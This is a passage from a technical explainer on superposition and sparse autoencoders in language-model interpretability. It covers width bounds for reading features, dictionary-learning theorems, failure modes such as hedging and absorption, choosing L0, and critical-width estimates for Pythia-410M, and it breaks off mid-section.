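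A linear readout can work even when coherence is high. For example, the readout vector for the feature "cat" has to be nearly perpendicular to the direction of the feature "happy", but the two feature directions can be nearly parallel. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of nearly parallel directions that a linear map can still read, by giving all the directions a shared component that the readout vectors ignore. This requires long vectors. If the feature directions and readout vectors all have lengths close to 1, a linear map can't read nearly parallel directions.

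### Solving for each input separately

Compressed sensing searches for a list of feature values that reproduces h and has few nonzero entries, which takes more computation than applying a fixed formula to h. The usual method, basis pursuit, chooses the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce h exactly.

For this to work, no two sparse lists may produce the same activation vector. If f and f′ each have at most k nonzero entries, their difference has at most 2k. The two lists are therefore distinguishable as long as the directions never combine 2k or fewer nonzero values into the zero vector. The restricted isometry property is a stronger version of this condition. With W as the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, it requires that

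(1 − δ)|f|² ≤ |Wf|² ≤ (1 + δ)|f|²

for every list f with at most 2k nonzero entries. If δ is small enough, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse list exactly. Random directions have the property with high probability once the width exceeds a constant times k ln(n/k). The same expression appears in the critical width of trained toy models, although that concerns which features a network keeps.

Elhage and colleagues point out that compressed-sensing algorithms are much more powerful than the toy network's readout. The minimum width for compressed sensing therefore limits how much superposition the toy network could sustain, and the network may well fall short of that limit.

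Now take n = 1,000,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.25, and set every unknown constant to one:

- Sparse optimization needs about 10 × ln(100,000), or 115 dimensions.
- The linear construction needs about 100 × ln(1,000,000)/0.25², or 22,000 dimensions.

A layer of width 4,096 lies between them. By these figures, its activations would contain enough information to determine all the feature values, but a single linear map couldn't be relied on to extract those values for every input.

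These figures are useful only for scaling. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant of 2 for sparse optimization, which raises 115 to 230. The constant in Garg and colleagues' construction is about 4, which raises 22,000 to 88,000. Neither linear figure is a minimum. Garg and colleagues' lower limit is only about 2,700, again with its unknown constant set to one, so the theory doesn't settle whether some linear map would work at 4,096. The success criteria also differ, since sparse optimization returns exact values and the linear map only has to come within 0.25.

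The growth rates are more dependable. Raising the number of active features, k, from 10 to 20 raises the sparse-optimization figure from 115 to about 216 and the linear figure from 22,000 to 88,000. Multiplying the total number of features, n, by ten raises either figure by only about a fifth. As with the critical width, a good estimate of k matters much more for a forecast than a good estimate of n.

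### A linear map followed by a threshold

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so it falls between these two kinds of readout. In the one-neuron example, the ReLU made rare features almost perfectly readable, so it might also remove the k².

A nonlinear readout doesn't reduce the order of the necessary width if it has to work on every input. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either on or off, and require only that a threshold separate the two cases. The necessary width is still of order (k²/ln k) ln(n/k), and replacing the threshold with an offset and a ReLU doesn't change this. A ReLU removes interference that is small compared with the signal, but if k active features combine to give an inactive feature the score of an active one, no threshold can separate the two.

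Ivanitskiy and colleagues turn this into a test for any given set of directions. Their features are also on or off, and a readout succeeds if its nonzero outputs are exactly the active features. For an inactive feature, the highest possible score is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. For an active one, the lowest possible score is 1 minus the sum of the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. A threshold that works on every input exists only if, for every feature, the highest inactive score is below the lowest active score. Checking this takes little more than sorting the overlaps, whereas the exact condition for compressed sensing is hard to verify for a given set of directions.

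If every overlap had the same size, equal to the Welch bound, the test would allow up to about √m/2 active features, or 32 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. Such even arrangements exist only for certain combinations of n and m, so 32 is an idealised figure. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem guarantees success only up to two active features, though the true limit may be higher.

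Few real inputs produce errors as large as the worst case. The overlaps between random directions have a typical size of 1/√m and random signs, so k of them usually add up to about √(k/m) rather than k/√m. For k = 10 and m = 4,096, this is 0.05. Across a readout of a million features, the largest such sum is about five times the typical one, or 0.26. Keeping the largest sum below a fixed ε requires a width proportional to k ln n, which grows linearly rather than quadratically with k.

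Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a result of this kind for features that are active independently of each other. The threshold for each feature is one half plus its average interference. If the directions are evenly spread and their coherence is well below 1/ln n, the readout identifies the active features with high probability for k up to the order of m/ln n. This grows much faster than √m, but the constants outweigh this advantage at realistic sizes. For the idealised arrangement above and a 1% chance of failure, the guarantee covers only about 16 active features on average, half the worst-case figure of 32. It is lower because the proof is looser, not because random inputs are harder than worst-case ones.

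The width condition in Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, has all its constants filled in. Vompa fixes a set of k active features, lets them take any values up to 1 in size, and draws the directions at random. Without noise, a linear readout estimates every feature to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

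In the worked example with δ = 0.01, this gives 6,100 dimensions for ε = 0.25. For ε = 0.5, which is enough to tell whether a feature is on or off, it gives 1,530. Vompa checked the theory with 40,000 simulated trials at each of many settings. A Gaussian approximation to the failure rate became accurate as failures became rare.

This is consistent with the result of Garg and colleagues, who require every set of features to be readable. There are more than 10⁵³ ways to choose ten features out of a million, and for random directions, nearly all of those sets may be readable while a few are not.

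Weak features are a bigger practical problem. An active feature can be separated from the inactive ones only if ε is less than half its value. Detecting a feature at a tenth of full strength therefore needs ε below 0.05, for which Vompa's condition requires about 153,000 dimensions. This figure is pessimistic because it allows the other nine features to be at full strength. Still, a readout of this type will lose weak features long before strong ones.

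### Thresholds for computing with features

A network also has to compute with its features. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask how wide a layer must be for the next layer to compute the logical AND of every pair of features. In their model, exactly k on/off features are active, chosen at random, and the feature directions are also random. Each pair has its own threshold unit, which measures h along wᵢ + wⱼ. Without interference, this measurement would equal the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2).

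Li and colleagues find sharp thresholds. When k and n are large, the network almost always fails just below the threshold width and almost always succeeds just above it. With the cutoff for each unit at 3/2, the chance of any error vanishes at a width of 8k ln n if ln k is much smaller than ln n. Moving the cutoff close to 2 reduces this width to 2k ln n. The higher cutoff helps because pairs with at most one active feature vastly outnumber pairs with two, which makes false alarms the greater danger. For the expected number of errors to vanish, the width must be 16k ln n with the first cutoff and 4k ln n with the second, because many units share the same features and an unlucky draw can produce many errors at once.

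In the worked example, ln k isn't negligible. The fuller formulas give widths between 1,370 and 2,580, less than a twofold difference, even though the best and worst of the four constants differ eightfold.

Applying the same theory to single features gives the case closest to a sparse autoencoder's encoder. The width needed to identify every active feature, with the best cutoff, is about

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))².

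This comes to about 550 dimensions, with the best cutoff at 0.71 instead of one half. The formula is exact only in the limit of large k, so at k = 10 it is a rough guide.

| Readout | Inputs | What counts as success | Width for n = 1,000,000 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization | Every input with at most k active features | Exact values | 115 to 230, depending on the constant |
| Linear map and threshold | Random set of k on/off features | Every feature correctly on or off | About 550 |
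| Threshold unit for each pair | Random set of k on/off features | Every AND correct | About 1,370 with the best cutoff |
| Linear map | A fixed set of k features, with random directions | Every value within 0.25, with 99% probability | 6,100 is enough |
| Linear map | Every input with at most k active features | Every value within 0.25 | 22,000 to 88,000 is enough, depending on the constant |

A layer of width 4,096 therefore looks more than wide enough to detect ten strong features on a typical input, borderline for measuring their values, and too narrow if the readout must never fail. With 100 active features instead of ten, the detection formula gives a required width of about 6,900, which exceeds the layer's width.

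### Directions and inputs that aren't random

The more favourable rows of the table assume random directions. Borobia and colleagues tested this assumption on 40 released matrices: 24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from a language model. For each matrix, they calculated the least interference that any linear readout could achieve, averaged over pairs of features. Random directions of the same shape were within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, while the released matrices were all between 0.6% and 20% above it.

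The excess arises because some features lie in more crowded parts of the activation space than others. This unevenness seems to reflect what the language model has learned. When the researchers compared ten of the model's layers with those of a randomly initialised copy, autoencoders trained on the copy came within 0.7% of the minimum.

An average excess of 20% is tolerable, but the most crowded features are affected more. Borobia and colleagues also calculated the number of active features at which there is at least one feature that no linear rule can read correctly on every input. The released matrices reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions did. These matrices are learned dictionaries, whose columns may differ from the network's true feature directions, so the result is only indirect evidence about the network.

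Real inputs aren't random either. Toy networks tend to give perpendicular directions to features that occur together, which would make typical inputs easier to read than the random theory predicts. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is helpful, but it causes interference for a readout that must also recognise Christmas in July.

### The amortization gap

An encoder uses the same weights on every input, so reading the features takes one quick calculation. Sparse optimization starts afresh each time. A common version looks for the values f that minimise

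½|h − Wf|² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₙ|),

where λ controls how strongly the method prefers small and zero values. The algorithm FISTA does this in repeated steps. It compares Wf with h, adjusts f to reduce the difference, and sets small values to zero. Those corrections let it remove interference that a single linear measurement would leave in place. The accuracy lost by using a fixed encoder instead is the amortization gap.

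Barin Pacela and colleagues measured how well the two approaches recover features from artificial data with random directions. Each active feature took a value between 0 and 1, and the score was the average correlation between the true features and their best-matching estimates. They varied the width for data with n = 50, 100 or 200 features, of which k = 3, 5 or 10 were active. When FISTA was given the true directions, its recovery jumped from poor to near-perfect at a width close to 2k ln(n/k), as compressed sensing predicts. Sparse autoencoders also improved with width, but levelled off at correlations of 0.2 to 0.5.

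More data didn't help the autoencoders much. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the ReLU and TopK versions stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 examples. The JumpReLU version got worse, falling from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

The researchers also tested combinations of features that were missing from the training data. In training, the features active alongside feature 1 always came from the first half of the list, but in the test they all came from the second half. An encoder can do well in training by treating the features that usually accompany feature 1 as evidence for it, but this fails when those features change. FISTA with the true directions does not depend on a training distribution. With up to 10,000 features and 10 active, its estimates had a correlation with the true values of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and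 at least 0.83 on new ones.

Barin Pacela and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each method's output to predict whether feature 1 was above 0.5. With 100 features and 47 dimensions, the classifier was right on about 88% of new feature combinations with FISTA's estimates and 68% with the raw activations. It did worse on the autoencoders' latents than on the raw activations. A probe or latent that looks reliable on familiar text may therefore fail when the same features appear in new combinations, even if the activations still determine the features' values.

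However, these comparisons overstate the amortization gap. FISTA had the true directions, while each autoencoder had to learn its own, so the difference in scores reflects both a poor encoder and a poor dictionary. When the researchers kept an autoencoder's learned dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, the correlation hardly changed, remaining at about 0.15 to 0.4, so most of the loss came from learning the wrong directions. TopK with 100 features was an exception because it had learned a much better dictionary.

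The experiments also used widths at which a fixed encoder should struggle even with the right directions. For 100 features with 10 active, the formula for a linear map and threshold gives a width of about 265, but the test used only 47 dimensions. The amortization gap should be large in layers this narrow. In a layer several times wider than the formula requires, a fixed encoder with the right directions should lose little on strong features, and a slower solver would mainly help with faint ones.

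As a compromise, Vompa added correction steps to the encoder and trained the dictionary along with them. All the versions used 32 active latents and a dictionary four times the layer's width. On the image model CLIP, a standard TopK autoencoder explained 70% of the variance in the activations. Four correction steps raised this to 75%. Matching pursuit, which selects one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, reached 76%.

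On the language model Qwen3-4B, explained variance was about 99.9% for every version, so Vompa also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. The rise was 0.100 with TopK, 0.041 with matching pursuit, and 0.132 with sixteen of the other correction steps. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large values in the language model's activations, which matching pursuit can remove before searching for smaller ones. These results show that a better encoder can improve reconstruction in real models, but not that it recovers more of the true features, which are unknown.

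How much a stronger solver could help also depends on how densely networks pack their features. If the next layer must use a feature immediately, a linear map and a threshold must be enough to read it, so a fixed encoder could in principle read it too. Vompa suggests that language models could instead refine their estimates over several layers and so use features that no single-step encoder can separate. Theoretical work shows that transformers can run such iterative algorithms, but we don't know whether trained models do, and Vompa calls the connection speculative.

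## Predicting whether training will find the right dictionary

The calculations so far used known feature directions, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from a sample of activation vectors. This is difficult because a dictionary with the wrong directions can still reproduce an activation vector by using different values. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input gives them the values 2 and 1. The activation vector is (2, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 produces the same vector from the values 1 and √2, so this vector alone is not enough to determine which dictionary is right.

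With more data, sparsity can determine the feature directions. If two features are active on each input, each activation lies in the plane spanned by the directions of those two features. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 along the direction of feature 1. The same idea works when more features are active per input, provided the features occur in different combinations. If features 1 and 2 always fire together, no intersection isolates either direction, and a dictionary method has little information for separating them.

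The classical theorems on dictionary learning require sparse features, directions that don't overlap too much, and sufficiently varied samples. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a recent version. It assumes that at most k features are active, that no combination of 2k or fewer directions comes close to cancelling, and that every set of k features occurs together on some inputs, with varied values. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary that meets the same overlap condition can rebuild the activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with even one fewer direction must use at least 2k latents on some input.

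Real data can't come close to satisfying the assumption about variety. With 10,000 features and k = 50, there are about 10¹³⁵ possible sets of k features. Later results require much less variety, but they all require some inputs on which the features occur separately.

The network must also represent its features as straight directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies classifiers whose labels depend on n sparse variables through a smaller number of linear measurements. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are independent measurements, a classifier with the lowest possible loss represents the measurements linearly. It also preserves the condition on cancelling directions, so all n variables remain recoverable even when n is greater than m. In a narrower layer, the best representation is generally nonlinear. With eight measurements, nonlinear encoders beat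 linear ones at widths 2, 4 and 6, and both had almost zero excess loss from width 8. If a layer is too narrow, the directions a dictionary is trained to find may therefore not exist.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, a sparse autoencoder may not find it. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified autoencoder that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder. They assume that the features are independent and that no two feature directions have a positive overlap.

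An autoencoder of this kind can have the true directions and still give the wrong values. If three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature is the strongest, but its latent is smaller than the first feature's, and the third feature is missing. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing.

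In both examples the directions are right and only the values are wrong, as in the one-neuron layer with two opposite features. A better readout wouldn't help in the first example, because the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation.

Cui and colleagues prove that these errors disappear as p approaches zero. The true directions then minimise the loss, and the latents have the right values. But "extremely sparse" is a strong condition, requiring almost every input with any active feature to have exactly one. If features are independent, about 95% of such inputs have exactly one at k = 0.1, and practically none do at k = 50.

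The condition on overlaps also rules out any layer with more than twice as many features as dimensions, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with one another. Cui and colleagues also prove that the solution is unique, but only for a dictionary with exactly as many latents as features. Larger dictionaries can have other solutions. For example, 2m latents that point both ways along any m perpendicular axes let this autoencoder reconstruct every activation perfectly, whatever the features are.

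Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, let the encoder and decoder have different directions. They also cover related methods such as transcoders, which predict one layer's activations from another's. In the same limit of extreme sparsity, an autoencoder minimises the loss exactly when it rebuilds each feature perfectly on inputs where that feature is active alone. (The 2m latents along arbitrary axes pass this test as well, so minimising the loss still doesn't guarantee recovery.)

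Training can also get stuck before it reaches the lowest loss. Suppose an autoencoder has two latents, only the one with the larger response can fire on each input, and the features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If latent 1 responds more strongly than latent 2 to both features, it fires for both. If it responds equally to both, its best decoder direction is halfway between them, and it reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Latent 2 never fires, so it receives no gradient and doesn't improve. Some training methods restart these "dead" latents from new positions.

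Tang and colleagues prove that a local minimum of this kind exists for every way an encoder can group features under shared latents. Their analysis doesn't show how often training reaches these bad minima, guarantee that training converges, or estimate how much data it needs.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes training all the way to a correct dictionary. The analysis allows several active features per input, as long as that number stays constant as n grows. It requires the feature directions to be almost perpendicular and each feature to have a substantial average value when active. Features must also seldom occur together, so that when one is active, the chance that any particular other feature is active is far below 1/√n.

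For 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1%. Even if the features are independent, each is active with probability k/n, so k must be far below √n, which is 100. Related features such as "December" and "Christmas" fail the test by a wide margin. So does every pair of a general feature and a more specific one. For example, "a US city" is active whenever "Detroit" is.

If the conditions hold, the smallest dictionary that fits the data is essentially unique, and finding it doesn't require knowing n in advance. Every other dictionary that meets the conditions is this smallest one with some features split into several parts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat splitting as an unavoidable ambiguity rather than a failure of identifiability.

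Bias adaptation is a training method that adjusts each latent's offset until the latent fires on a chosen fraction of the inputs. The proof covers a simplified version with fixed offsets, random feature directions, and features of similar frequency. It shows that, given enough latents, each feature ends up with at least one latent pointing almost exactly along it. The chosen fraction has to be well above 1/n, and when the layer has far more features than dimensions, it also has to be well below m/n.

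The proof needs an impractically large dictionary. If three equally strong features are active on each input and each latent fires on 1% of inputs, it requires about a million latents per feature. It needs this many because it treats the latents as learning independently, so every feature needs a latent that happens to start close to it. In real training, once a latent has learned a feature, that feature drops out of the remaining error and the other latents move elsewhere. In the simulations, a few latents per feature were enough.

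The limit on co-occurrence was better supported. Chen and colleagues simulated 256 features in 48 dimensions with 2,048 latents, and recovery fell sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached 1/√256, or about 6%. They also found that features much rarer or weaker than the others were harder to learn.

In all three analyses, recovery depends on sparse features with limited interference. Cui et al. and Tang et al. assume that features are almost never active together, and they study the minima of the loss but not how training reaches them. Chen et al. allow features to be active together and analyze the training process, but their result requires balanced features and a modified method. None of the theorems covers general and specific features that fire together, which are very common in language. The theorems show which changes in the data should make recovery harder, but their thresholds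 don't carry over to a language model.

### When the objective favours a wrong dictionary

More data and better optimisation may not fix the remaining errors. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) shows that several of them can remain even with unlimited data, because the objective favours them. Its analysis takes the part of the activation that the dictionary hasn't yet explained, projects it onto a candidate direction, and measures how much of the projection exceeds a sparsity threshold.

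This can lead to merging, for example when two perpendicular features each have value 1. When both are active, their sum has a projection of 1.41 on the direction halfway between them, but only 1 on either true direction. If they are usually active together, the halfway direction accounts for more of the activations than either true direction.

Merging and splitting follow directly from the objective and the data. Absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs, depends on what the dictionary has already learned. Each new direction changes what is left to explain, and therefore which direction is best to add next. The same process can lead training runs with different random seeds to learn different dictionaries.

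The ICML paper also distinguishes between recovering a feature's direction and recovering the pattern of inputs on which it is active. Neither implies the other. The shrinking and vanishing examples have correct directions and wrong activations. For the opposite case, let a be the direction of a general feature and b the direction of a specific one that never occurs without it, both with value 1. Then

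a + b = 1.5a + (b − 0.5a).

Peng and colleagues use an identity of this form to show that a dictionary with directions a and b − 0.5a can fire on exactly the right inputs, and so detect the specific feature correctly. But adding b − 0.5a to the activations to strengthen that feature would also weaken the general one.

Direction and activation coincide under some conditions, such as when inputs with a single dominant feature determine the result. A one-layer encoder can add an amortization gap to these problems.

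### Choosing the dictionary size

The failures also depend on settings the trainer chooses, so a forecast has to include them. A dictionary with too few latents tends to produce hedging, in which one latent mixes several correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two perpendicular features. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 was active on a fifth of those inputs and no others. Ideally the latent would have represented only feature 1, but its direction also picked up a component of feature 2, about a quarter as large as its component of feature 1.

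We can reproduce this by hand if the encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1. If that direction points exactly along feature 1, the average squared error is 0.05, because the latent misses feature 2 on 5% of inputs. Tilting it 13 degrees towards feature 2 adds a small error when feature 1 is active alone but reduces the error by more when both are active, so the average falls to 0.038.

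The latent represented feature 1 correctly when the two features fired independently, but it picked up a negative component of feature 2 when they were negatively correlated. A stronger sparsity penalty could prevent mixing when the correlation was weak and positive, but it didn't help in the other cases.

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same effect in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. If the old latents had not been hedging, their directions should not have shifted that way. On Gemma, the shift was much smaller in larger dictionaries, but it was still above the random baseline at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested.

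A larger dictionary makes absorption more likely. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for US cities that fails to fire on New York and Detroit because latents for those cities fire instead. The two features from the hedging experiment show why absorption happens. With two latents along the true directions, an average of 0.30 latents are active per input. If the direction of latent 2 is the sum of both features, latent 2 alone can reconstruct inputs that contain feature 2 just as accurately, and the average falls to 0.25. A penalty on active latents therefore favours this second dictionary, in which latent 1 does not fire on any input that contains feature 2.

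Shrinking the dictionary to avoid absorption brings back hedging. A matryoshka autoencoder is meant to avoid absorption by also training the first few latents to rebuild the activations without the rest. Those latents are in effect a very small dictionary, and Chanin and colleagues found that hedging affects them more. Adjusting each nested group's weight in the loss improved the balance between absorption and hedging but eliminated neither.

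Splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent from a smaller one. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. With 512 latents, one latent fired on most words beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" words, and a separate latent fired on most of them. Much larger dictionaries could again detect the whole "a" group.

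A theorem by Peng and colleagues predicts this return. If L0 matches the number of active features and training comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, a large enough dictionary recovers the activation patterns of both general and specific features. Smaller dictionaries recover features that are common enough compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. The guarantee is weak because the proof leaves the constant unspecified. If all 10,000 features were equally common, the theorem would not guarantee that a dictionary of 5,000 latents recovers any of them.

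This seems to contradict the finding that absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but the difference may come from L0. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in their small dictionaries and 128 in their largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the temporary loss of the "a" feature disappeared. Some of the apparent effect of dictionary size may therefore come from allowing too few active latents.

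### Choosing L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of active latents per input, has a correct value, close to the number of features that are really active. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off, because allowing more active latents makes the reconstruction more accurate but harder to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested their claim on artificial data using BatchTopK autoencoders, which fix the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so L0 doesn't have to be a whole number.

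Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so an average of k = 2 were active on each input. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. At L0 = 2, the autoencoder learned every direction exactly. At L0 = 1.8, the latents for those four features each picked up a component of the feature they were correlated with, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlations were negative, the added components were negative too.

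The cause is the same as in hedging. When the autoencoder can't use a latent for every active feature, it can rebuild part of a missing feature by adding that feature to the latents that usually fire alongside it.

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active. At L0 = 11, the autoencoder again learned the true features. At L0 = 18, it learned many correct latents and some that mixed features. At L0 = 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and those for common features were the worst. Setting L0 too low was worse than setting it too high, although the common view is that any sufficiently low value is safe.

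At L0 = 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, while an autoencoder with the true features had an error of 4.88. Someone using the standard comparison, reconstruction accuracy at equal sparsity, would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary.

The features in these tests were perpendicular and fewer than the dimensions, so there was no superposition. Correlation alone was therefore enough to spoil the dictionary. The tests don't show how much superposition would change the best L0.

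To find a good L0 when k is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train autoencoders at several L0 values and compare how strongly their decoder directions project onto typical activations. Most features are absent from any given input, so most directions in a clean dictionary should have projections near zero. Directions that mix many features have larger projections. In the 50-feature test, this measure was lowest at the true value of 11.

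On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 32,768 latents, the measure rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also most useful for detecting labelled concepts when L0 was around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and the highest target in Gemma Scope 2 is 150, so these autoencoders may be mixing correlated features. However, 200 is not a direct measurement of k and may not apply to other models.

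There may not be a single right L0. At L0 = 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders worked better than others at a high L0, perhaps because their latents have separate thresholds. In the artificial data, their L0 also tended to settle near the true value over a wide range of penalty strengths.

### Making training runs agree

We can't compare a dictionary learned from a language model with the true one, but we can easily train two dictionaries and compare them with each other. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines autoencoders as identifiable if two of them, trained separately on unlimited data, would have nearly the same directions and latent values, apart from order and sign.

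Agreement between separate training runs is necessary for recovery, since two different dictionaries can't both be the true one. But it isn't sufficient, because the runs can converge to the same wrong dictionary if the objective favours hedging or absorption.

Nelson and colleagues prove that using the same directions doesn't guarantee the same latent values. For example, a dictionary containing (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 can represent the vector (2, 1) exactly in both of the ways given at the start of this section, each with two active latents. Two encoders could therefore use this dictionary and activate different latents.

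To rule this out, the combinations of latents that occur must not overlap too much. Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property so that it covers only the combinations that appear in the data, which makes it practical to check. They take the latents active on either of two inputs and sum each latent's squared overlaps with the others. The average of these sums should be close to zero. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be 79/768, or about 0.10.

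The theorem also requires accurate reconstruction and varied data. For every feature, there must be pairs of inputs that have only that feature in common, and no two features may always occur together. These conditions on the data are far weaker than requiring it to include every set of k features. If all the theorem's conditions hold, the differences between two runs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

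Nelson and colleagues propose three changes to a TopK autoencoder:

- Latents can be negative, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite.
- A penalty discourages overlap between latents that are likely to be active together.
- The encoder refines its estimate over five steps instead of calculating it in one.

They tested the changes on artificial data with 4,096 random feature directions in 768 dimensions. With a standard TopK autoencoder, matched directions from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, and the sets of active latents overlapped by 11%. With all three changes, these figures rose to 0.999 and 99.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard method because the artificial features took both positive and negative values, and a standard latent can represent only one sign.

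The changes were less successful on real activations. On the small language model Pythia-160M, the standard method had a cosine similarity of 0.81 and an overlap of 40%. Allowing negative latents raised these to 0.87 and 63%. All three changes together gave 0.80 and 38%, slightly worse than the standard method, although they gave the most accurate reconstruction. The scores dropped in the same way on the image model DINOv2 with the five-step encoder. Nelson and colleagues blame optimisation, arguing that the more powerful encoder can represent good solutions but training doesn't reach the same solution each time.

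On Pythia, the overlap penalty worked as intended, reducing the average sum of squared overlaps from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the figure for random directions. But runs with the penalty agreed less on which latents were active than runs with negative latents alone did. Low overlap is therefore useful evidence about a trained dictionary, but it isn't enough alone to predict that another run would find the same one.

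### Which conditions can be checked

In the table, "before" and "after" refer to training the dictionary, not the network. Several conditions can be checked in advance only for concepts already labelled in the data.

| Condition | When it can be checked | Failure expected if it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Features add up along straight directions | Before, for a few known features | No correct dictionary exists, and latents approximate curved features in pieces |
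| Few features are active on each input | After, and only indirectly, by comparing several values of L0 | Values shrink or vanish, and several dictionaries fit equally well |
| True feature directions overlap little | Not at all; after training, only the learned directions can be checked | The same activation has several sparse descriptions |
| Features occur apart as well as together | Before, for labelled concepts only | Merging, or absorption of a general feature by specific ones |
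| Features have similar frequencies and strengths | Before, for labelled concepts only | Training misses rare or weak features |
| The dictionary has at least as many latents as there are features | Not directly, because n is unknown; after training, adding latents can reveal hedging | Hedging |
| L0 is close to the number of active features | After, by comparing several values of L0 | Too low: nearly all latents mix correlated features. Too high: some latents do |
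| The encoder can compute the right values | After, by comparing it with a slower solver that uses the same dictionary | Directions are right, but latents fire on the wrong inputs or with the wrong strength |
| Training reaches a good minimum | After, and only in part, from dead latents and disagreement between runs | One latent covers several features while others never fire |

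## Measuring the statistics in a trained model

The formulas for the critical width and for reading features back require the number of features, n, and the number active on one input, k. They work better if we also know how often each feature is active. The experimenter chooses these numbers in a toy network, but in a trained language model we can observe the activations and the text, neither of which includes a list of features.

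In theory, n and k can still have definite values. Under Peng and colleagues' assumptions, any dictionary with fewer than n directions needs at least twice as many active latents on some input, so we could look for the dictionary size at which the required number of latents jumps. But the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, which autoencoders trained on language models don't achieve, so researchers rely on rougher estimates.

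### Pythia-410M

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, counted the latents of a sparse autoencoder and treated each as a feature. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on three layers of Pythia-410M, a language model of width 1,024, using 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. They counted a latent as live if it fired on more than one token in 100,000, and used L0 as k.

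At layer 12 they found 28,665 live latents and an L0 of 218.3, so the average latent fires with probability p = 218.3/28,665, or about 0.0076. Their formula for the number of features that fit in one dimension is 1/(p ln(1/p)), which comes to 26.9. Dividing 28,665 by 26.9 gives a critical width of about 1,065.

| Layer | Live latents | L0 | Estimated critical width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31,006 | 234.9 | 1,147 |
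| 12 | 28,665 | 218.3 | 1,065 |
| 16 | 29,169 | 249.0 | 1,186 |

All three estimates are slightly above the model's actual width. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the model can't give its features perpendicular directions and must be in superposition. That conclusion doesn't depend on the critical width. If the 28,665 latents are features, giving them perpendicular directions would take 28,665 dimensions, so the layer is in superposition whatever its critical width.

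A critical width above 1,024 would instead mean that the layer drops some features. According to the formula, layer 12 has room for 27,568 features and drops the other 1,097. But the autoencoder learned all 28,665 latents from that layer's activations, so the layer can't have dropped them. Either some latents aren't features, or the formula underestimates how many features fit in the layer.

The 4% gap between 1,065 and 1,024 is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the formula's multiplier, which Sarkar and Deka assume is 1. Some work on compressed sensing uses a multiplier of 2, which gives 2,130. In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, full representation began about a third above k ln(n/k), which would put the critical width here at about 1,400. Their approximate theory gives a multiplier of exactly 1 only because they spread active values evenly between 0 and 2. Unequal frequencies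 raise the critical width further.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict:

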